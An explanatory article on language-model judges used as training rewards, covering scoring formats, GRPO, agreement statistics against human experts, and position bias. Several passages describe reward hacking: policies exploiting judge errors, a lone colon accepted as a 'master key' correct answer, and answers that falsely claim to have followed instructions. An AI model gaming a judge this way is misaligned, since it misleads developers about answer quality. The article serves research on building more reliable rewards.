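# Language-model judges as reward: agreement with human experts and exploitable biases

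## How a language model's verdict becomes a reward

A language-model judge is a language model that grades another model's text. Developers either prompt an existing model for a verdict or fine-tune a model to give one. They use judges to evaluate models and, increasingly, to train them by reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model (the policy) produces answers, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts toward the answers with higher rewards. For evaluation, it may be enough that the judge agrees with people on the answers that models ordinarily write. During training, however, the policy keeps changing its answers in whatever direction raises the reward, and it can begin to produce answers unlike those on which anyone has compared the judge with people.

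Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a final number in mathematics with the known answer or by running a test suite on code. The result of the check is the reward. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on its page for the model Kimi K2, gives mathematics and competition programming as typical tasks of this kind, and writing a research report as a task usually regarded as non-verifiable. Medical advice is another non-verifiable task. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the quality of an open-ended answer depends on correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning all at once, a combination that no test suite covers.

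The older remedy is a scalar reward model, a network that developers train on human choices between pairs of answers and that outputs a single number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that it needs many comparisons and tends to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. A judge can get by with fewer human labels because it starts from a model that already follows written instructions, but it may still pick up superficial features. Developers who use judges hope that grading an answer is often easier than writing one, a principle that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, call widely recognized in this kind of training.

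Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) had a language model choose the better of two answers according to written principles. Those choices were used to train a reward model, which was then used to train the policy. In 2023, MT-Bench used GPT-4 to grade chatbots' replies to multi-turn questions, and judges became a standard evaluation tool. By 2025, judges were grading each new answer during training, as the policy produced it. Rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a single prompt, had been used mostly for evaluation until Gunjal and colleagues used them as the reward. *Open Rubric System* (2026) lists six further papers from 2025 and early 2026 that use rubrics similarly. Several groups also trained model-based verifiers in 2025, which are judges that compare a response with a known solution. They replace matching rules that are too rigid for free-text answers.

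### Where judges supply the reward today

Developers that publish their training recipes now use judges well beyond chat. Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that ranks its own creative writing and answers to open-ended questions by comparing them in pairs against a mixture of rubrics. For complex instructions, a code interpreter checks constraints it can verify, such as length limits, and a judge checks those that require understanding. An additional check looks for answers that claim to have followed the instruction but haven't. Moonshot also trained a judge to flag individual sentences that make factual claims the context doesn't support. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes extending judges to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce artifacts, using several alternative rubrics to limit reward hacking, which means raising a reward without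 doing the task better.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further and drops scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself acts as the judge, and DeepSeek trains its grading and its writing together on rubric-guided data. DeepSeek does this in specialist models, more than ten of which then serve as teachers for the final model, so the judge's preferences reach the final model indirectly. DeepSeek says this method makes scoring highly robust and needs little human annotation. The robustness claim deserves some caution, because a judge and a policy that share the same weights plausibly share mistakes too.

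*Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) describes a more conventional split, with rules for mathematics and multiple-choice questions and "generative reward models", a common name for judges that supply rewards, for open-ended tasks. In *Thomson* (2026), a judge labels every sentence of a long research report as material, supporting or non-essential. Each label has a weight, and the average weight is one of the report's rewards. A separate call grades the style of the whole report and favors flowing prose over bullets and tables.

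### Four ways to ask for a verdict

Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe alongside a blood thinner, and the policy writes an answer. Software puts the question, the answer and instructions into a prompt for the judge, then extracts a verdict from the judge's reply. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the prompt includes an instruction to grade strictly and source material to check the answer against. The judge runs at a low sampling temperature, which makes its verdicts less random, and the software forces any total outside the range from 0 to 1 back into it.

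In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the patient and names the better one. The judge in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which helped to train the model CompassMax-V3-Thinking, first writes a rubric and an evaluation, then answers A, B or TIE. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) turns preferences into a number for each answer by comparing it with all the others to the same prompt and taking its share of wins, so an answer that beats five of seven others gets 5/7, or about 0.71. This takes more computation than scoring each answer separately, because eight answers make 28 pairs but need only eight calls for single scores. For this reason, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used single scores for most of their experiments in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

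A single score needs only one answer: the judge reads the reply to the patient and gives it, say, 7 on a scale from 0 to 9. Whole numbers produce many ties, though. Liu and colleagues therefore set aside the digit that the judge prints and use the probability it assigns to each possible digit:

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the judge's probability for the score $x$, rescaled so that the ten probabilities sum to 1. A judge that puts 60% on 7, 30% on 8 and 10% on 6 gives a reward of 7.2, and one that splits evenly between 7 and 8 gives 7.5, though both might have printed a 7.

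A reference-based judge also receives a correct answer, such as a pharmacist's note that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, and decides whether the response matches it. In the set-up that Zhao and colleagues study, the judge answers YES or NO, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0 respectively. The reference is meant to make the task easier, because the judge only has to compare two texts, which requires no knowledge of pharmacology. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a graded version, in which the judge scores the response against the reference from 1 to 10 and the software rescales the score to between 0 and 1.

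A rubric breaks the question into parts. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to their four kinds of criterion, a rubric for the patient's question might look like this:

| Criterion | Kind | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | Essential | 1.0 | yes |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | Important | 0.7 | yes |
| Names a safer painkiller | Optional | 0.3 | no |
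| Avoids telling the patient to stop the blood thinner | Pitfall | 0.9 | yes |

The reward is the normalized weighted sum

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The answer in the table earns 2.6/2.9, or about 0.90. Dividing by the total weight makes long and short rubrics comparable. Mahmoud and colleagues write the formula so that it also allows negative weights: a criterion can describe a fault, and the response earns the absolute value of the weight when the judge finds the fault absent.

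This scoring method has variations. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program for the criteria that a program can check and lets the judge award half credit on the rest. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. The developer then doesn't have to choose numerical weights, but can't see how the judge combined the criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that, with fixed weights, different patterns of verdicts can earn the same sum. In the patient example, an answer that never mentions bleeding but meets the other three criteria earns 1.9/2.9, the same as an answer that warns of bleeding, avoids the pitfall and leaves out the rest.

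### From eight verdicts to one update

A reward of 0.90 means little on its own, since every answer to an easy question might receive as much. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes eight replies to the patient, and the judge's verdicts give them rewards of 0.90, 0.76, 0.76, 0.66, 0.55, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.41. GRPO calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward, about 0.63, from the reply's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update makes the four replies with positive advantages more probable and the four with negative advantages less probable. Clipping limits how far a single step can go.

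Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a reply receives the same advantage. When the verdict is favorable, sentences that had nothing to do with it therefore become more likely along with those that led to it. Only differences within the group count, so the judge's errors steer training only when they raise some replies relative to others. Overrating all eight replies by the same amount does no harm, and if all eight receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

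The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with many samples per prompt, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to that prompt. Liu and colleagues drew 8, Gunjal and colleagues 16, and *DeepSeekMath* 64, and every sample must be graded. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment with 32 prompts per step and eight responses to each, so fifty steps came to 12,800 graded responses. The judge cost about $12 in total, but it was a small commercial model and the run was short. When Liu and colleagues used judges that reason at length before scoring, they gave the judge four nodes with eight GPUs each, as many as they used to train the policy, and 1,200 steps took around 120 hours. Mahmoud and colleagues cite cost as part of the reason weak judges remain common in rubric training.

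Many versions of GRPO also include a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of a fixed earlier model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* presents such a penalty as the standard protection against over-optimizing a reward model. Because the penalty depends only on distance, it limits a move toward better answers as much as a move toward answers that the judge wrongly scores highly. Liu and colleagues left it out after finding that it did not improve their policies.

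### Wrong verdicts, and who checks the judge

A judge makes a false positive when it accepts a bad response and a false negative when it rejects a good one. The false-positive rate is normally the share of bad responses that the judge accepts, but some studies use another denominator. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues report 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives for GPT-4o-mini on science questions, as shares of all the criteria it graded, whether met or unmet. The false-positive figure would be higher as a share of the unmet criteria alone.

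The two errors affect a policy differently. A false negative lowers a good answer's reward relative to the rest of its group, so the policy learns less than it could have, though other good answers may still be rewarded. A false positive rewards a bad answer. If the reward came from something the policy can easily repeat, later groups will contain more answers like it, and the judge will keep rewarding them.

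Judge exploitation is the part of a rise in the training judge's score that comes from the judge's errors and not from better answers. The training judge is the one whose verdicts are the reward, and its score can't reveal exploitation because the score includes the errors. Measuring exploitation takes a reference evaluator that has no part in the reward, which can be a stronger judge, a panel of judges or a rule-based checker. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as training judge, and graded the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The training judge and the panel scored the same responses to the same prompts, with the same rubrics and weights, so any gap between the two rewards had to come from the verdicts. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to label the data on which they fine-tuned smaller judges,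 and later used it as the reference evaluator to grade the policies trained with those judges.

Other studies separate the judge used for reward from the judge used for evaluation less cleanly. *Autorubric* takes its reward from one commercial model and checks the trained policy with another, but the check uses freshly generated responses. Both the judge and the text therefore changed, and the paper calls the comparison inconclusive. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both for the reward and to evaluate the trained policies. Their rubric method beat a plain single score by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Some of that gain could come from exploiting the judge's habits, although the physicians' rubrics were not used in the main training runs. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was smaller, at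 up to 7%, but it is safer evidence because the correct answers are known.

Mahmoud and colleagues treat their panel of stronger judges as a better reference than the training judge, but they do not call it ground truth. They argue that the panel can be trusted because its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

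## How closely judges agree with human experts

Claims that a judge grades as well as a person are based on measures of agreement, and the result depends heavily on which measure is used. The same set of verdicts can have an agreement rate of 92% and a kappa of 0.46, and neither figure measures how many bad answers the judge accepts.

### What the measures count

The agreement rate is the share of items on which judge and human give the same verdict. If human graders accept 900 of 1,000 answers, and a judge accepts 880 of those and 60 of the 100 they rejected, the agreement rate is 92%.

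| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans accept | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Humans reject | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The judge and the humans agree on 920 answers (880 + 40), an agreement rate of 92%. That is only two percentage points above the 90% that a program would score by accepting every answer without reading it.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

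$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the agreement rate expected by chance. The humans accept 90% of the answers and the judge accepts 94%. Two independent raters with those acceptance rates would both accept 84.6% of the answers and both reject 0.6%, so $p_e$ is 0.852 and kappa is 0.068/0.148, or about 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. By convention, researchers call a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect.

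Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, 8% in the example, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were pooled and paired at random, about 14.7%. Alpha is therefore also about 0.46. The two measures are usually close for two raters and simple labels, but alpha also works for larger groups of raters and for numerical scores. Some researchers calculate alpha across repeated runs of a single judge, where a high value shows only that the judge's verdicts are consistent, including any bias toward the answer in one position.

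Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A label's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's uses of the label that were right) and recall (the share of the humans' uses that the judge matched). The judge in the example has an F1 of 0.96 for "accept" but only 0.50 for "reject", because it rejects only 40 of the 100 bad answers and a third of the answers it rejects are good. Its macro-F1 is 0.73.

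The false-positive rate is 60%. This is probably the most important number in the example for a developer who wants to use the judge as a reward, and the other measures don't reveal it. A stricter judge that accepts 780 of the good answers and 20 of the bad ones agrees with the humans less often, on 86% of answers, and its kappa is also 0.46, but its false-positive rate is 20%. As a reward, it would reject more good answers but reinforce far fewer bad ones, so a developer who picked the judge with the higher agreement rate could easily pick the worse reward.

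### When kappa misleads

Kappa also depends on the proportion of good answers in the sample. The judge in the table accepts about 98% of good answers and 60% of bad ones. With those rates fixed, its kappa is 0.38 when half of the answers are good, 0.46 when 90% are, and 0.21 when 99% are. Kappas from samples with different proportions of good answers are therefore hard to compare.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe an extreme case in which kappa is 0 for excellent and terrible judges alike. RewardBench is a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be preferred, and its standard loader puts that answer in position A every time, so the correct label is always "A". If a judge picks A on 95% of the pairs, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 95%, which makes kappa 0. When Norman and colleagues randomized the positions,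 their judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

Some researchers avoid kappa for this reason. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) had two people label 200 pairs of answers. Their raw agreement was 92%, and both called 183 of the pairs equivalent. The researchers therefore reported the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (0.84) and Gwet's AC1 (0.918), two alternatives to kappa that do not drop sharply when nearly all the labels are the same. But these measures can make a judge look better than it is. The judge in the worked example would score about 0.84 and 0.91, even though it accepts most bad answers. A developer with the full table of verdicts is better off reading the false-positive rate directly from it.

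### MT-Bench and the treatment of ties

The best-known evidence that language-model judges agree with people comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Six models answered the 80 two-turn questions of MT-Bench, which range from travel writing to algebra. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared pairs of answers, with the people casting about 3,000 votes. On the first turn, GPT-4 and a human agreed on 85% of comparisons, while two humans agreed on 81%.

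Those figures exclude every comparison that either judge called a tie, which removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and humans. GPT-4 read each pair of answers in both orders, and Zheng and colleagues recorded a tie whenever its preference changed with the order. With ties included, GPT-4 and a human agreed 66% of the time on the first turn, and two humans agreed 63% of the time. On the second turn, the rates were 66% for GPT-4 and a human and 67% for two humans.

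Chance agreement is about 50% with two verdicts and 33% when a tie is allowed as a third. After a rough correction for chance, 85% agreement without ties becomes 0.70, and 66% agreement with ties becomes 0.49. GPT-4 does about as well as the human raters in both cases, but agreement is much lower for both when ties count.

Zheng and colleagues call their graduate students experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers, but they were not specialists in the subjects of the questions. The crowd data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. On 3,000 of these votes, GPT-4 agreed with the crowd 87% of the time without ties, compared with 84% for Claude and 83% for GPT-3.5. With ties included, GPT-4 reached 64% and the other two only 53% and 54%. The gap was smaller without ties because the weaker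 judges gave fewer decisive verdicts, and that calculation left out the rest. These votes have no human–human agreement figure for comparison, because each question was judged only by the user who asked it.

Some disagreements were not clearly GPT-4's mistakes. When an MT-Bench labeler chose differently from GPT-4, the researchers showed the labeler GPT-4's explanation. Labelers found the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. The experiment can't show whether the explanations raised points the labelers had missed or were persuasive because they were fluent.

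Agreement also depended heavily on which models had written the answers. When the two models were similar in strength, GPT-4 and the humans agreed about 70% of the time, even with ties excluded. Agreement rose to nearly 100% as the difference in the models' win rates grew. In GRPO, however, the judge ranks several answers that a single policy wrote to the same prompt. These are likely to be closer in quality than answers from a strong model and a weak one, so the 70% figure is probably a better guide to that task than the 85%.

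### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues repeated the comparison in March and April 2026 with 21 judges from nine providers. They used 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons and added RewardBench and JudgeBench. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers, and its labels record which answer is objectively correct, whichever one people might like better. These are the results for six of the judges on the two benchmarks that differ most:

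| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 0.40 | 68% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 66% | 0.28 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 83% | 0.44 | 85% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 81% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 96% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 96% | 0.84 |

On MT-Bench, every judge's agreement rate was 34 to 41 percentage points above its kappa. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can explain only part of this gap. With three equally common labels, an agreement rate of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78, but the best judge's kappa was only 0.51. The rest of the gap probably arises because their agreement rate excludes comparisons that humans called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them. Their warning against relying on raw agreement still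 holds, though the treatment of ties seems to matter as much as chance.

The kappas on MT-Bench, from 0.38 to 0.51, are also close to the 0.49 obtained by correcting GPT-4's 2023 result, though the comparison is only approximate because the two studies handled answer order differently. Agreement with the MT-Bench labelers still seems to have barely improved in three years, even though the models have. This is probably because the labelers agreed with each other at about the same level, which leaves a judge little room to do better by matching one person's preferences. A benchmark of this kind is useful for ruling out very weak judges but not very useful for finding the best of the others.

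JudgeBench separates the judges much more clearly, with kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench, where it agreed with the labels only 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss 120B are particularly relevant because Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies against each of them. The two judges are only two points apart on MT-Bench but 18 points apart on JudgeBench. A developer who had checked them only against human preferences would have had little reason to pay for the stronger judge.

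These results may understate what current judges can do. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning to make the comparison fair, and working through a problem before grading it is likely to help most with correctness. New models have also come out since April.

### Experts grading against rubrics

*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes professional reasoning, tests judges on grading against expert-written rubrics, which is a different task from choosing the better of two answers. For 101 tasks, two experts and several judges marked which criteria the responses of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had met. The kappa between the two experts was 0.589. The average kappa between a judge and each expert was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On macro-F1, the experts scored slightly higher than the best judge, 0.813 to 0.802. *PRBench*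 uses o4-mini as its judge because it was cheaper.

A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. Suppose two experts each reach the right verdict on 90% of criteria, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 82% of the criteria, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A judge that was always right would agree with each expert on 90%. On the same assumptions, a judge that agrees with each expert on 82% of criteria is about as accurate as either of them.

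But a judge that is as accurate as the experts, and reaches the human–human level of agreement, can still be a poor reward. One reason is that the agreement rate measures how often mistakes occur, not where. Experts' mistakes may be spread over many kinds of answers, in which case they add noise to the reward that largely cancels out over many updates. A judge may instead make the same mistake every time an answer has a certain feature, and a policy can learn to produce that feature.

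### Medicine and mental health

Medicine has the largest body of comparisons with specialists. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026 in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*. They could compare agreement rates with human experts across 13 of the studies, and these ranged from 0.66 to 0.96 with a median of 0.83. Kappas, which they could compare across 10 studies, ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 with a median of 0.78.

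Those medians come from different sets of studies, so they don't show that chance accounts for only five points of agreement. In one study that reported both measures, the judge agreed with the experts 80% of the time but had a kappa of 0.59. The numbers may also be somewhat too high overall, since researchers have less reason to build a study on a judge that agrees poorly with experts.

Judges agreed with experts more often on narrow questions. A judge that checked 13,290 factual statements in summaries of hospital stays agreed with experts on 89% of them, while agreement on rubrics for mental-health counseling was 73%. Agreement was lowest, at 66%, when GPT-5.2 sorted links between biomedical terms into four categories. Four categories leave more ways to disagree, so that result is not necessarily worse than 73% on an easier scale.

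Measured agreement can depend more on the human standard than on the judge. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, a judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items but matched the majority of experts on only 51%. The first standard is very lenient, because when experts split on a yes-or-no question, either verdict matches at least one of them.

Agreement with human graders can vary widely between judge models applying the same rubric. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) wrote 16 messages in the voice of people with delusions or hallucinations, based on published clinical cases, and collected replies from four models. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped them define seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply validates the delusion. Two people graded the 64 replies independently,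 with a kappa of 0.80, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Measured against this consensus, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75, a Qwen model 0.68 and Kimi K2 0.56. A majority vote of the three scored 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

Gemini's 0.75 is not directly comparable to the humans' 0.80, because the humans' figure compares two individuals, while Gemini's compares a judge with a consensus from which discussion had probably removed some mistakes. A judge as accurate as either person would therefore probably score above 0.80. The two people had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so the study does not show how closely the judges would match psychiatrists.

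The results for single criteria are more informative about reward than the overall kappa of 0.74, which averages over large differences between them. On whether a reply fails to suggest professional help, Gemini matched the consensus perfectly and the three-judge vote reached a kappa of 0.97. On whether a reply embellishes the delusion, the vote reached only 0.34. Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is more abstract and harder to tie to specific wording. With 64 replies per criterion these kappas are imprecise, but a difference this large is unlikely to be noise alone. A policy rewarded on these criteria would get a reliable signal about suggesting professional help but an unreliable one about embellishing the delusion, which is arguably the more dangerous fault.

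The clearest shortfall in agreement appears in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024). For each of 25 questions in their own field, ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better of two answers, one by GPT-4o and one by GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4, as the judge, agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the judge's agreement above chance was roughly half that of the specialists.

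Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised both of its figures by four points, but with 25 questions, four points is one question. The instruction had mixed effects on narrower judgments, which were based on about ten questions each. Agreement about accuracy in dietetics rose from 56% to 67%, and agreement about clarity in mental health fell from 70% to 40%.

The explanations the researchers collected are more informative than these small percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a few nonspecific symptoms. Dietitians objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates and ketogenic diets. GPT-4 often missed harmful or inaccurate advice of this kind, and in explaining its choices it tended to repeat details from the answers and credit them for following the instructions. It also tended to treat a more detailed answer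 as clearer, whereas the specialists often wanted something short that a patient could absorb. If GPT-4's judgments were used as the reward, these errors would reinforce the answers that a medical developer most needs to discourage.

Szymanski and colleagues suspected that models learn lay preferences because most people who give training feedback are not specialists. They recruited ten lay raters per field online and gave them the same comparisons. The lay raters agreed more with the ordinary GPT-4 judge than with the version told to act as an expert, whereas the specialists agreed more with the expert version. This fits the suspicion but doesn't prove where the preferences came from. It also suggests that developers should be careful about using agreement with crowd workers to justify a judge for specialist work.

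Two differences probably help explain why judges matched experts in *PRBench* but not in the study by Szymanski and colleagues. The *PRBench* judges were newer, and they marked specific criteria that experts had written, so much of the expertise was already in the prompt. In the other study, GPT-4 had to work out what makes dietary advice good. No study described here changes one of these differences while keeping the other fixed, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered.

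### Legal judgments

Legal grading tests judges on much longer texts. In *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models draft the decisions of Chinese appeal courts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores each draft from 0 to 5 on four qualities. As a check, four legal experts graded 50 of the cases. On whether the appeal succeeds, the kappa between judge and experts was 0.452, which is moderate agreement on the conventional scale, though the paper calls it substantial. The paper doesn't report how well the four experts agreed with each other on these cases, so one can't tell how much of the disagreement reflects a weak judge and how much reflects difficult law.

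The Spearman correlations between the judge's scores and the experts' were 0.77 for reaching the right verdict, 0.71 for reasoning, 0.63 for applying the law and 0.45 for the facts. These correlations measure how closely the judge and the experts rank the drafts in the same order. They don't measure whether the scores themselves match. A judge that scored every draft one point higher than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them without ever giving the same score.

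Uniform leniency of that kind can lower the agreement rate, but it cancels out in GRPO and doesn't affect rank correlation. Even so, a good rank correlation across 50 cases doesn't show that a judge will work well as a reward, because it partly reflects differences in difficulty between cases. If the judge and the experts both give high scores to easy cases and low scores to hard ones, the correlation will be good even if the judge can't tell which of eight drafts for a single case is best. Testing that would require experts to rank several answers to each prompt.

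### Ordinary answers

In most of these comparisons, the answers came from general-purpose models that hadn't been trained to score well with the judge being tested. The agreement rate from such a sample is an average over ordinary answers, so rare kinds of answers hardly affect it, even if the judge gets every one of them wrong.

GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, but it often failed in a small test of judging math answers. Zheng and colleagues gave it ten math questions with answers from two weak models, showing each pair of answers in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked directly. The failures dropped to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved each problem separately and was then given its own solution as a reference.

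In one study from the healthcare review, Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts and reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators, but only 0.24 on concepts that the researchers had deliberately altered. That is a large drop for a strong model, though part of it could come from a different mix of labels, which affects kappa. Judges can also agree well with people on ordinary solutions and still accept a master key, such as a lone colon, as a correct solution.

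The figures in the worked example can change greatly when only the answers change. Suppose that the 60 bad answers the judge accepted all share a feature, such as a confident claim to have followed official guidelines, and that a trained policy writes bad answers with this feature half the time, while its other answers keep their old proportions. Although the judge applies the same standards as before, its agreement with the humans falls from 92% to about 49%. The share of answers it accepts rises from 94% to 97%, while the share the humans accept falls from 90% to 48%.

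## Bias toward position, length and presentation

A language-model judge may systematically favor the answer presented first, the longer answer, or the one with headings and citations, regardless of content. Agreement rates can hide such a bias because the favored answer is often the better one. To isolate a bias, researchers change one feature, keep the substance the same, and check whether the verdict changes.

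### Position

In a swap test, the judge compares the same two answers twice, with answer A first and then with answer B first. If it picks a different answer the second time, the order decided the verdict. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which this happens:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[c_{AB}^{(i)} \neq c_{BA}^{(i)}\right]$$

Here $c_{AB}$ is the answer the judge picks when A comes first, and $c_{BA}$ is the one it picks when B comes first. Each pair counts as 1 if the two choices differ and 0 if they match.

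Swapping the order of two answers can change a judge's verdict even when random sampling is turned off. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small open-weight judges this way on 100 comparisons. Repeating the comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, which ruled out random variation. Swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

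The flip rate has no direction, so it can't tell a judge that always favors one slot from a judge that is merely inconsistent. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used a signed bias score for this purpose. Five judges compared 50 pairs of identical answers, and the score was

$$b = P(\text{picks first}) - P(\text{picks second})$$

A judge scores +1 if it always picks the first answer, −1 if it always picks the second, and 0 if it calls every pair a tie.

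In Norman and colleagues' study of 21 judges, two had similar flip rates but differed greatly in how strongly they favored one slot. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B flipped on 19% of pairs and MiniMax M2.7 on 18%. In a separate set of runs, the first slot's share of wins was 19 percentage points from an even split for Qwen, but only 2 points for MiniMax. Qwen's verdicts were also the most repeatable in the study, with an alpha of 0.99 across repeated runs, so a developer who tested only repeatability would have ranked it first.

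Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, sorted the changed verdicts of three judges on pairs of news summaries:

| Judge | Changed verdicts | Picked first slot both times | Picked second slot both times | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 8% | 83% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 142 | 27% | 48% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 0.1% | 87% | 12% |

The other changes are presumably between a tie and a preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly and consistently favors whichever summary comes second. DeepSeek V4-Flash changes its verdict much less often, and when it does, the direction varies.

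Zhang and colleagues also show why a single order is not enough to measure this. Let $\theta$ be the judge's preference for answer A and $\beta$ the pull of the first slot. The log-odds that the judge picks A over B are then

$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta, \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta$$

Suppose a judge picks A 88% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are about 2 and 0, so $\theta$ (the preference for A) and $\beta$ (the bias toward the first position) are both 0.5, and half of the apparent preference for A when it comes first is due to position. A judge with no position bias and twice the preference for A would also pick A 88% of the time when A comes first, so testing only that order can't distinguish the two. The estimates of $\beta$ were −0.11 for DeepSeek V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Excluding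 ties, these judges would pick the first of two equally good summaries about 45%, 24% and 1% of the time, respectively.

A bias measured on one task may not hold on another. In Norman and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from an even split on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini preferred the second of two summaries, but it favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026).

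Position bias has fallen since the first studies of judges, for which Norman and colleagues cite flip rates of 25% to 50%. The 17 judges they measured in 2026 averaged 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where the answers are harder to grade. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on about 4% of MT-Bench pairs and 2% of JudgeBench pairs. Weaker judges flipped much more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. GPT-4o-mini went from 13% to 38%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 8% to 25%. Position bias also depends on the task. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare responses containing advertisements. The most consistent judge still gave inconsistent verdicts after 24% of swaps, and the average was 31%.

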